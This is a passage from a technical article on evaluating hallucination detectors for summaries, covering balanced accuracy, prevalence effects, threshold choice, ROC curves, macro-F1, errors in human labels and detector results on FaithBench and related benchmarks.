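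Detectors with similar scores can also disagree about which texts are unfaithful. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo with a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model whose average balanced accuracy was within about a point of GPT-4-turbo's. Of the texts that at least one detector flagged, both flagged fewer than 50% on five of the 14 datasets and fewer than 65% on nine. Someone who studied a summariser's mistakes by reading only the flagged texts could therefore reach different conclusions with each detector.

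Averaging over datasets also hides how much a detector's performance varies between them. LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard ranks detectors by their mean balanced accuracy over eleven datasets, only some of which contain summaries. GauntletScore's mean was 79.5%, but its sensitivity ranged from 57.9% (on the CNN/DailyMail summaries) to 92.7%, and its specificity from 60.5% to 96.0%.

There is nonetheless an argument for a single number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that sensitivity and specificity give no clear winner when each favours a different detector. They recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a detector to compare language models. Its equivalent on another scale is Youden's J:

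J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

If a detector is equally accurate on two models' output, the expected gap it measures between their hallucination rates is the true gap multiplied by J. Detectors A and B both have a J of 0.2, so both would shrink a ten-point gap to two points. They are equally good for this purpose, but not necessarily for screening, where someone has to deal with the 70 misses or the 630 false alarms.

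### What changes with prevalence

Sensitivity uses only the unfaithful summaries and specificity only the faithful ones. Adding more summaries of either kind leaves both unchanged on average, as long as the new ones are as easy to judge as the old. Balanced accuracy then stays the same too. Precision and the error rate among passed summaries do change. If p is the prevalence, the share of summaries that really are unfaithful, then

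precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

unfaithful share of passed summaries = (1 − sensitivity) × p / [(1 − sensitivity) × p + specificity × (1 − p)]

For detectors A and B, these formulas give the following results. Balanced accuracy is 60% in every row.

| Prevalence | Precision, A | Precision, B | Unfaithful share of passed, A | Unfaithful share of passed, B |
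|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 56% | 44% | 25% |

The error rate among passed summaries can be low mainly because few summaries were unfaithful to begin with. At a prevalence of 2%, 1.6% of the summaries that detector A passes are unfaithful, compared with 2% without any detector. Similarly, precision can be high mainly because errors are common. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested a detector on answers to science questions, where wrong answers outnumbered right ones three to one. The detector flagged 56.9% of the wrong answers and 29.7% of the right ones, so its precision was 85%. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, its precision would have been about 18%.

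The share of unsupported texts varies widely even within LLM-AggreFact. It is about 8% in one dataset and 77% in another, so a detector's precision on one dataset is a poor guide to its precision on another.

Balanced accuracy can change on a new set of summaries even if the proportion of unfaithful ones is the same. The unfaithful summaries may contain subtler errors, or the faithful ones may paraphrase more heavily. When Tang and colleagues grouped CNN/DailyMail summaries by the age of the system that wrote them, balanced accuracy was about ten points lower on average for the newest group than for the oldest. A detector's score on old summaries may therefore overstate its accuracy on new ones.

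### How thresholds are chosen

If a high score means a summary is likely unfaithful, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Detectors A and B could even be the same program run with a high and a low threshold.

The simplest threshold is a fixed value. *MiniCheck* uses the midpoint of each detector's range, usually 0.5. Where labels exist, researchers often pick the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. They should pick it on separate data, as Collot and colleagues advise, and keep the test set for measuring the result.

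Another method sets the threshold to meet an acceptable miss rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applies it to programs that look for fire in images. To miss no more than 5% of fires on average, two detectors needed typical thresholds of 0.277 and 0.420 under one scoring rule, so the customary 0.5 was too high for both. At that target, they raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire. With a target of 1% and the least suitable scoring rule, false alarms rose to about 20%. The same procedure would work for summaries, but its guarantee holds only on average and only if new summaries resemble those used to set the threshold. It can also produce many false alarms when a detector is poor at separating faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. Detector B, for example, has to flag 70% of faithful summaries to keep its miss rate at 10%.

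Tuning a separate threshold for each dataset, as Laban and colleagues did for SummaC, can make a detector look better than it would be on new material. In *MiniCheck*, the trained version of SummaC had an average balanced accuracy of 71.3% with tuning for each dataset and 62.1% with a fixed threshold. The best MiniCheck model's accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%. Its lead over SummaC was about four points with tuning and almost 13 without, and only the results without tuning apply to a user who has no labels to tune on.

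Tang and colleagues show why one threshold rarely suits every dataset. They compared CNN/DailyMail summaries, which reuse much of the article's wording, with one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, which paraphrase more. Detectors gave the XSum summaries lower consistency scores even when the summaries were faithful. The best threshold for every detector was therefore lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and using one dataset's threshold on the other causes false alarms or missed hallucinations.

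The method of tuning thresholds can change how detectors rank. On CNN/DailyMail summaries by the newest systems, Tang and colleagues measured 70.3% for the trained version of SummaC with a threshold tuned for each dataset and 61.0% with a single threshold. QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2% with a single threshold, and went from third place to first. Thresholds chosen on small datasets probably fit accidental features of those datasets, which would explain why QuestEval did better with less tuning.

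Choosing the threshold on the test set is worse, because it selects whichever value happened to work best on those summaries. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) did this in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, which tests a detector that measures how a summarising model spreads its attention over the source. Even with this advantage, the detector reached only 57.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 57.6% on XSum, compared with 69.9% and 74.3% for the best MiniCheck model at a fixed threshold. The detector's scores are probably a little too high, but this does not affect the paper's conclusion that the method works poorly on summaries.

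### ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, with one point for each threshold. Guessing gives a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right, and Youden's J is a point's height above that line.

Detector A lies at (0.10, 0.30) and detector B at (0.70, 0.90). Both points are 0.20 above the diagonal, and one curve can pass through both. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful summaries follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between A's and B's would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 65% each, raising balanced accuracy from 60% to about 65% without changing the underlying model. On the same curve, reducing the miss rate to 5% would mean flagging about 81% of faithful summaries.

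The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) condenses the whole curve into one number. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful summary as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the bell curves in the example, the area is about 0.70.

This number measures how well a detector ranks summaries, and it does not depend on the threshold or on prevalence. It can therefore reveal a good detector that scored badly only because its threshold was unsuitable.

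However, a user has to run the detector at one threshold, and the area does not show how well it performs there. Two curves with the same area can cross, so one detector is better when false alarms must be rare and the other when misses must be rare. An area of 0.69 may also sound more useful than it is. The science-question detector above had that area, and at one threshold it missed 43% of wrong answers and flagged 30% of right ones. A judge that only answers "yes" or "no" gives a single point instead of a curve, but researchers can still calculate its balanced accuracy.

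The area also doesn't measure whether a score is a reliable probability. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 contain hallucinations. *HalluScan* (2026), a test of detectors on models' responses to instructions, found that the best-calibrated detector had an area of just 0.527, close to guessing. Another had an area of 0.638, but between 39% and 69% of the texts it scored from 0.05 to 0.20 contained hallucinations. A user who treated those scores as probabilities would have accepted many texts that contained hallucinations.

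Finally, a single area can combine easy and hard errors. In machine translation, one of the attention-based measures that Onyshchuk and colleagues tested had an area of 0.94 for translations completely detached from the source, but only 0.63 for those that kept some connection to it. A test set with mostly detached translations would make the measure look much better than one with mostly partial errors.

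### Why macro-F1 can give a different ranking

Macro-F1 also gives each class equal weight, which makes it sound much like balanced accuracy. The difference comes from precision. The F1 for unfaithful summaries is equal to

2TP / (number flagged + number unfaithful)

so a detector that flags far more summaries than are really unfaithful gets a low score. Detector A flags 120 when 100 are unfaithful, and detector B flags 720. As Opitz explains, macro-F1 favours detectors whose verdicts have roughly the same class mix as the labels. This is why A scores 59% and B only 34%. Passing everything would score 47%, well above detector B.

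The macro-F1 ranking depends on the prevalence of unfaithful summaries. If 500 of the 1,000 summaries were unfaithful, detectors A and B would both have a macro-F1 of 56%. If 900 were, B would score 59% and A 34%. Each detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three cases, so its balanced accuracy is always 60%.

Collot and colleagues report a case from real evaluations in which the two measures favour different detectors. They compared two judges that checked for safety-rule violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke the rules.

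| | More sensitive judge | More specific judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 68% | 71% |
| Raw accuracy | 85% | 90% |

Collot and colleagues call the more sensitive judge the right choice because they want to compare how often different models break the rules. It catches 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. That may or may not be worthwhile for someone who reviews every flagged response by hand.

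The paper also reports 100,000 simulations of choosing among three judges to rank five models. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The advantage over macro-F1 is modest. The simulated judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates were also drawn at random from 0 to 1, so some judges were worse than guessing, whereas real candidates usually differ less from one another.

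A further complication is that researchers use the name macro-F1 for two different formulas. Some average the F1 scores of the two classes, as above. Others average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, and then combine the two averages:

2 × average precision × average recall / (average precision + average recall)

Opitz notes that the results can differ by up to 50 percentage points. Both formulas give 59% for detector A, but for detector B the second gives 57% instead of 34%. If a paper reports macro-F1 without the formula, readers may not be able to tell whether a detector like B is nearly as good as A or far worse.

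The choice between balanced accuracy and macro-F1 matters less when the classes are about equally common. Seo and colleagues chose macro-F1 to deal with uneven classes, but they had already sampled their data to contain about as many supported as unsupported statements. After they corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases, 44% of the statements were unsupported. At that prevalence, the two measures should usually rank detectors similarly, but their values are not interchangeable. On evenly split data, detector A has a balanced accuracy of 60% and a macro-F1 of 56%.

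### The figures a report should give

*Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) lists balanced accuracies for several summary detectors in a column headed "Accuracy", without sensitivity, specificity, thresholds or confidence intervals. One detector scored only 53%, which Agrawal suggests was partly because the program counted any failure to extract facts from the text as a hallucination. That should produce false alarms, so a low specificity would support the explanation, but readers can't check this because the paper reports only the average of sensitivity and specificity.

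A useful report of a detector's accuracy gives five things:

- Sensitivity, with the number of unfaithful summaries tested.
- Specificity, with the number of faithful summaries tested.
- Prevalence in the test set, and whether the researchers rebalanced the data.
- The threshold, and which data they used to choose it.
- Confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity, as well as for any combined score.

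Readers who know a detector's sensitivity and specificity can put their own prevalence into the formulas above. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, GauntletScore had a sensitivity of 57.9% and a specificity of 95.0%. If 3% of a company's summaries were unfaithful and the detector worked equally well on them, about 26% of its flags would be right, and about 1.3% of the summaries it passed would be unfaithful.

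Balanced accuracy needs a confidence interval because unfaithful summaries are often scarce. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% interval of 69.8% to 83.0% for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail. Most of that uncertainty comes from sensitivity. GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unfaithful summaries, which gives an interval of roughly 45% to 70%. Narrowing the sensitivity interval to five points either way would take about 375 unfaithful summaries. If 10% of summaries were unfaithful, annotators would have to label about 3,750 to find that many. Even on all 29,320 texts in the LLM-AggreFact test set, the interval for GauntletScore's average is two points wide, while the five best published detectors are within one point of each other.

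## Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Calculating sensitivity and specificity assumes that the human labels are correct. When a detector catches a hallucination that the annotators overlooked, its measured specificity falls. Researchers who re-examined published test sets found many such mistakes, as well as summaries on which careful readers disagree.

### How several verdicts become one label

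Several people usually judge each summary, and a rule combines their verdicts. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for two sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. FaithBench, which has four grades of severity, uses a third rule.

| Test set | What annotators judge | A summary counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | The whole summary, on a scale from 1 to 5 | all three experts give it a 5 |
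| QAGS-C | Each sentence, yes or no | at least two of three annotators accept each sentence |
| FaithBench | Spans of text | no span has a label worse than benign |

The rule for combining annotators' labels matters most for subtle errors. Suppose three annotators work independently and each has a 40% chance of noticing a wrong date in a summary. At least two of them will notice it 35% of the time, so a majority vote will label the summary faithful 65% of the time. A rule that requires all three to accept a summary will label this one unfaithful 78% of the time, but it also mislabels faithful summaries more often. If each annotator wrongly objects to 10% of faithful summaries, the stricter rule labels 27% of them unfaithful, compared with 3% for a majority vote.

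The QAGS-C rule takes a majority vote on each sentence, so it can label a summary faithful when all three annotators found a fault in it. This happens if each annotator objects to a different sentence, because every sentence still has two votes in its favour. The SummEval rule can wrongly label a summary unfaithful, because one expert's score of 4 is enough, and a score does not identify an error.

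Adding annotators helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a test set of answers based on retrieved documents. After two rounds of training, its annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed.

### How far annotators agree

The percentage of cases on which annotators agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each call 90% of summaries faithful at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

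alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agreed on 90% of the summaries, their alpha would be only about 0.44.

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues report an inter-annotator alpha of 0.749 for only the consistent and unwanted classes. Adding benign hallucinations as a third class lowers alpha to 0.679. If benign summaries count as consistent and the third class is "questionable", alpha is 0.582. Detectors' scores on FaithBench depend on the line between benign and questionable, so the 0.749 figure leaves out summaries that help determine which verdicts count as correct.

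Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. They worked alone in a first round, when agreement (alpha) was as low as 0, and discussed their disagreements in a second. Bao and colleagues take the low first-round agreement as a sign that even experienced people miss hallucinations. Discussion lets annotators point out errors that others missed, but it can also lead them to adopt a persuasive colleague's view, and a higher alpha does not show which happened.

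Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured a similar increase on four datasets, one of them consisting of summaries. Two experts re-labelled 222 examples on which language models had disputed the original label. Their agreement, on a comparable scale called kappa, was 0.486 before discussion and 0.851 afterwards. Crowd workers with little screening and no special training reached 0.074 on a separate selection of 400 examples.

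### Outside knowledge and double meanings

Annotators sometimes disagree because their instructions do not specify how much background knowledge to assume. Ding and colleagues, who created the VeriGray test set, give an example from golf. The source reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and had six by 1986. According to the summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket sees this as a paraphrase, while other readers see an unsupported claim.

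VeriGray labels the sentence Out-Dependent because the source supports it only together with outside knowledge. Annotators have to cite a reliable web page that supplies the missing fact, so they don't have to guess what a typical reader knows.

Another class, Ambiguous, is for sentences with two readings that would receive different labels. In one example, the source reports that a backlash in 2007 led a local government to move a chemical plant. The summary describes the plant as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move. Annotators keep both labels. Fewer than 1% of VeriGray's sentences are Ambiguous.

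VeriGray also divides supported sentences into Explicitly-Supported, where everything the sentence describes has an equivalent in the source, and Implicitly-Supported, where the reader has to infer something. The sentence saying that the ferry passengers "crossed a day later" would probably be Implicitly-Supported.

Ding and colleagues took their sources from FaithBench and dispute several of its labels. In one case, a summary of a passage about the 46th year of the Booker Prize gives the year as 2014. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this, but Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent. That disagreement comes from different rules, but another case looks like an annotation mistake. A summary says the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one, when the record was the five holes-in-one by all the players that day. Two of four FaithBench annotators called the sentence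 questionable and one called it benign, but it is Fabricated under VeriGray's rules.

VeriGray has also had errors, and Ding et al. thank a colleague for correcting dozens of them. They exclude Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences when they calculate balanced accuracy, so those scores cover only the clearer cases.

### Corrections in opposite directions

In June 2025, Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in their balanced sample of 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, including AggreFact's news summaries. Their search had three steps:

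1. Four language models judged every statement. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the models' reasoning in these cases, and 344 statements remained.
3. Two researchers read each remaining statement with its source and the model's reasoning, then recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable.

Two researchers found that 117 of the 1,749 statements were mislabelled and 159 were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases they reviewed, the model was wrong. The researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, which led to a second round of review.

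Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements. This raised every detector's macro-F1, but by different amounts. The seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model's score rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, but its rank among nine detectors fell from second to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4% and moved from third place to second.

The published totals imply that at least 67 of the 117 corrections across all 14 datasets changed "not attributable" (unsupported) to "attributable" (supported). In AggreFact-CNN, the set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, the number of statements labelled "not attributable" fell by 26, from 47 to 21. At most 12 of those 26 were removed as ambiguous, so at least 14 of the original 47 labels (30%) must have been changed to "attributable".

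Atasoy and colleagues found the opposite in May 2026. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,600 SummEval summaries and 235 from QAGS-C. Two of the researchers then acted as adjudicators. They reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label, and the first 100 of 242 such cases from SummEval. They chose "hallucinated" in 34 of the 41 cases and 73 of the 100. Some of these verdicts confirmed the original label, but the published percentages also show how many labels changed:

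| Test set | Disputed "faithful" labels changed to "unfaithful" | Disputed "unfaithful" labels changed to "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | 16 of 17 | 6 of 24 |
| SummEval | 56 of 61 | 22 of 39 |

AggreFact-CNN includes summaries from SummEval, so differences in the material are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The mix of labels probably contributed. Suppose 5% of "faithful" labels and 20% of "unfaithful" labels are wrong. In 1,000 summaries with 18.4% labelled unfaithful, as in the original SummEval, correcting the errors would change about 41 labels to "unfaithful" and 37 to "faithful". If the 1,000 were evenly split, as in Seo and colleagues' sample, the numbers would be 25 and 100.

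The standard of faithfulness may also have differed, since Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators applied their own definitions of hallucination. The models also affected the direction of the corrections, because a label could change only if a model disputed it. Gemini alone reported a hallucination in 25 of the SummEval cases, and GPT-5 Mini alone did so in two. A model that reports many hallucinations gives adjudicators many chances to change "faithful" to "unfaithful" and few to do the reverse.

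### What the reviewers did not check

Both studies re-examined only labels that a model had disputed. This is similar to discrepancy analysis in medicine, which uses a further test to decide cases where a new test and an imperfect older one disagree about a patient. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased results.

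In an extreme case, a detector that guesses at random disagrees with about 50 of 100 evenly split labels. If reviewers also decide those 50 cases at random, they will change about 25 labels to match the detector. This bias raises the detector's measured accuracy from 50% to 75%, although it is still guessing at random. Some medical researchers also re-test a sample of the patients on whom both tests agree, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it is unclear whether this removes enough of the bias. Atasoy and colleagues simply assumed that any label both models accepted was correct.

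The same problem makes MiniCheck's fall to fifth place less conclusive. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had disagreed with the labels from the ranking, but most of the remaining detectors were also large general language models and may give similar verdicts. Nobody reviewed wrong labels that only MiniCheck disagreed with. MiniCheck had the highest macro-F1 on the 159 ambiguous statements when scored against their original labels, at 30.9%, compared with 9.4% for o1. Those statements were in the set only because a large model had disagreed with their labels, so removing them was bound to help models that give similar verdicts. Seo and colleagues caution against applying their overall rate of wrong or ambiguous labels, about 16%, to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data.

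Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators saw the original label, both models' reasons and the spans that the models had marked as hallucinated. A specific objection can help an adjudicator find a real error, but it can also persuade them to accept a doubtful objection, and the researchers acknowledge that seeing this information may have influenced the decisions. If the two adjudicators could not agree, the case was settled by a vote in which the original label, each model and each adjudicator counted once. When both models had disputed the label, one adjudicator's support was enough to overturn it. This could have affected at most 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases, because the adjudicators initially agreed on the rest.

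Nahum and colleagues used a stricter design in which the experts, also two of the researchers, saw the examples in random order without the original labels or the models' verdicts. In a sample of 160 summaries from Maynez and colleagues' 2020 data, models disputed 63 labels and the experts changed 27. Reviewers therefore find many wrong labels even when they don't see a model's argument. Atasoy and colleagues, who did see the models' arguments, changed 78 of 100 labels in the SummEval cases. The two studies used different summaries and models, so the difference in their results does not measure the effect of seeing the arguments.

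### Errors that annotators overlook

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth, the labelled data that Vectara used in training HHEM, with a revised version. The two differ on 1,546 texts, of which 676 had no hallucinations marked in the original but have at least one in the revision. For example, a source reports that an illness affected 100 people, including 95 passengers and five crew, but the generated text gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Other newly marked hallucinations, such as inferences stated as facts, depend more on the standard used.

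One possible reason for such oversights is that annotators judge a summary by their general impression. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested this in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026). They had five language models judge every sentence in four test sets, then took the minimum and the mean of the verdicts for each summary. If annotators follow the strict definition, under which one bad sentence is enough to fail a summary, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

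The labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the test sets, and for three models on the other two. For the most accurate model, the correlations with the mean and the minimum were 0.47 and 0.39 on one set, but 0.41 and 0.39 on AggreFact-CNN.

The comparison has several weaknesses. HaluEval, one of the two test sets with the clearest results, contains no human verdicts on its summaries. Its "faithful" summaries are the ones published with news articles, and ChatGPT wrote the "unfaithful" ones. The other test set is mostly answers to questions, not summaries, and a reviewer could not classify 54% of the sentences sampled from it. The minimum is also more sensitive to the models' own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes their test could tolerate. On AggreFact-CNN, the models' estimated error rates were below that limit,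 but the confidence intervals extended above it.

The manual checks are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labelled faithful in which each of the five models rejected at least one sentence. They found this in 2% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 7% in DiverSumm, a set of longer summaries. A reviewer examined sentences that all five models had rejected and confirmed 10 of 13 as unfaithful in AggreFact-CNN and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but in the source the team's manager is six games from winning the title. Some of the other confirmed errors were only leftover website text, such as an invitation to click for more news.

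Sentence-level labels have the same problem. In TofuEval, all five models rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that annotators had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in four. One gave the number of a council resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. This suggests that about 6% of the "faithful" labels are wrong, although a sample of ten gives only a rough estimate. The check also doesn't show whether annotators missed the errors or noticed and excused them.

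### How wrong labels distort sensitivity

Suppose 100 summaries have the label "unfaithful", but 30 of them are faithful. A perfect detector flags only the other 70, so its measured sensitivity is 70%. If w is the share of "unfaithful" labels that are wrong, and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', then

measured sensitivity = (1 − w) × sensitivity + w × (1 − specificity)

The table applies this formula to a perfect detector and to two others, each with a specificity of 95%.

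| Wrong "unfaithful" labels | Perfect detector | True sensitivity 90% | True sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 81.5% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 64.5% | 50.5% |

Wrong labels also make detectors look more alike. When 30% of the labels are wrong, the gap between the two imperfect detectors shrinks from 20 points to 14.

The same number of mistakes has less effect in a larger class. If 900 summaries are labelled "faithful" and 30 of them contain a hallucination, the detector with 90% sensitivity has a measured specificity of 92% instead of 95%. However, overlooked hallucinations can make sensitivity look too high. Suppose annotators correctly label 100 unfaithful summaries and overlook 20 more. A detector flags 90 of the 100 but only five of the 20, because the overlooked errors are subtle. Those five count as false alarms. The detector's measured sensitivity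 is 90 out of 100, or 90%, but its true sensitivity is 95 out of 120, or 79%.

A detector can also score higher by copying the annotators' mistakes. Nahum and colleagues trained a small model, DeBERTa-v3, on uncorrected labels from the same four datasets they used for testing. It ranked second of nine models against the original test labels, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, but eighth against the corrected labels, with an area of 0.80. GPT-4o, which had not helped to select the labels for review, rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

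For medical tests without a reliable reference, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The same distinction applies to summaries, because a detector loses a point whenever it avoids an annotator's mistake and can score 100% only by repeating them all. No score against a fixed set of labels can therefore show that a detector is more accurate than the labels. That would require a better reference, such as new labels from experts who review the disputed cases and a random sample of the undisputed ones without seeing the original labels or the detector's verdicts.

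## How accurate detectors are on summaries

A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on the summaries in the test. MiniCheck 7B, the seven-billion-parameter trained detector, flagged about 65% of the unfaithful summaries in one test and about 30% in another. Many papers report only combined scores, but readers can often calculate sensitivity and specificity from them if they know how many faithful and unfaithful summaries the test contained. In the tables, ≈ marks figures calculated this way.

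### The same detectors on four test sets

In 2025, Tamber and colleagues compared seven trained detectors and six general language models on four sets of labelled summaries:

- AggreFact: news summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, older models that researchers had trained to summarise.
- RAGTruth: summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral.
- TofuEval: summaries of meetings, each focused on one topic, by GPT-3.5-Turbo and other language models.
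- FaithBench: summaries by ten models from eight families, selected because they are hard to judge.

They tested each language model with three prompts, and each trained detector on both whole summaries and single claims. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the whole-summary tests. The first three rows show language models prompted to reason before giving a verdict.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
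|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 62.5% |
| AlignScore (larger version) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |

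GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest average of any detector, at 77.4%, and the highest score on RAGTruth, at 85.1%. On FaithBench, the highest score with any of these methods was 68.8%, by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a prompt from the FACTS Grounding benchmark. GPT-4o's average is probably a little too high, since it is the best of 32 combinations tried on the same summaries.

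Changing the prompt changed a model's average score by several points. GPT-4o averaged 73.0%, 76.6% and 77.4% with the three prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 67.8% when it checked a list of claims but only about 58% with either of the prompts for whole summaries. A score for an LLM judge therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

The detectors in the table are within ten points of one another on AggreFact but up to 32 points apart on RAGTruth. Most of the trained detectors did fairly well on summaries from older systems and much worse on those from language models. TrueTeacher, which was trained on the mistakes of older systems, fell from 77.6% to 61.6%. HHEM-2.1-Open scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, although its training data included other examples from that collection. MiniCheck 7B stayed close to 80% on the first three sets. The sets also differ in subject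 matter and labelling rules, so the age of the summarisers may not explain the whole drop.

Tamber and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity for the first three sets, but their paper gives enough information to calculate both rates for FaithBench.

### FaithBench, a deliberately hard selection

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries that language models had written for Vectara's leaderboard. They wanted to spend their annotators' time on difficult cases, so they selected the summaries in four steps:

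1. They chose ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with a preference for small and cheap ones.
2. They ran five detectors on the summaries: TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, an entailment model called True-NLI, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it.
3. They kept 115 source passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging.
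4. After a pilot, they removed passages that contradicted themselves or contained stray captions and advertisements, as well as samples that required knowledge of European sport.

This left 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages. Two annotators labelled every summary, and a third labelled most of them. The passages are short, with a median of 184 words, but some are easy to summarise wrongly. For example, one passage mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary mistakenly put the song on the album.

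The best balanced accuracy Bao and colleagues report is 62.31%, from the claim-checking toolkit RAGAS running on GPT-4o. They also report macro-F1, and their hallucination rates imply that 501 summaries count as unfaithful and 249 as faithful. Balanced accuracy gives the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and with these counts, macro-F1 shows how that sum divides between them.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
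|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3% | ≈ 47% | ≈ 78% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2% | ≈ 26% | ≈ 96% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2% | ≈ 16% | ≈ 96% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.2% | ≈ 70% | ≈ 40% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | ≈ 9% | ≈ 95% |

Most of these detectors rarely flagged anything. GPT-4o missed about 420 of the 501 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged about nine faithful ones. The DeBERTa version of MiniCheck had almost the same balanced accuracy, but it flagged 70% of the unfaithful summaries and 60% of the faithful ones.

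#### Why the scores are not everyday accuracy

Testing detectors on summaries chosen because those detectors disagree lowers their scores, since at least one of them is wrong about every such summary. Suppose five detectors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All five are right on 59% of summaries, and they are almost never all wrong. They disagree on the remaining 41%, where each is right only 76% of the time. This 14-point drop comes entirely from discarding the summaries on which they agree.

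Three of the detectors in the table of FaithBench scores (GPT-4o, HHEM-2.1-Open and, through its underlying model, RAGAS) are related to the detectors used to select the summaries. The selection also lowers unrelated detectors' scores to the extent that they find the same cases difficult. But it can raise scores too, because it discards most summaries that fooled all five selecting detectors in the same way. FaithBench is therefore useful for comparing detectors on disputed summaries, but it can't show how often a detector would be right on a company's ordinary output. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for other samples.

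#### What the distribution of errors shows

Bao and colleagues also counted each detector's mistakes by type. For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector labelled consistent. The researchers took this as evidence of low sensitivity to the worst kind of hallucination.

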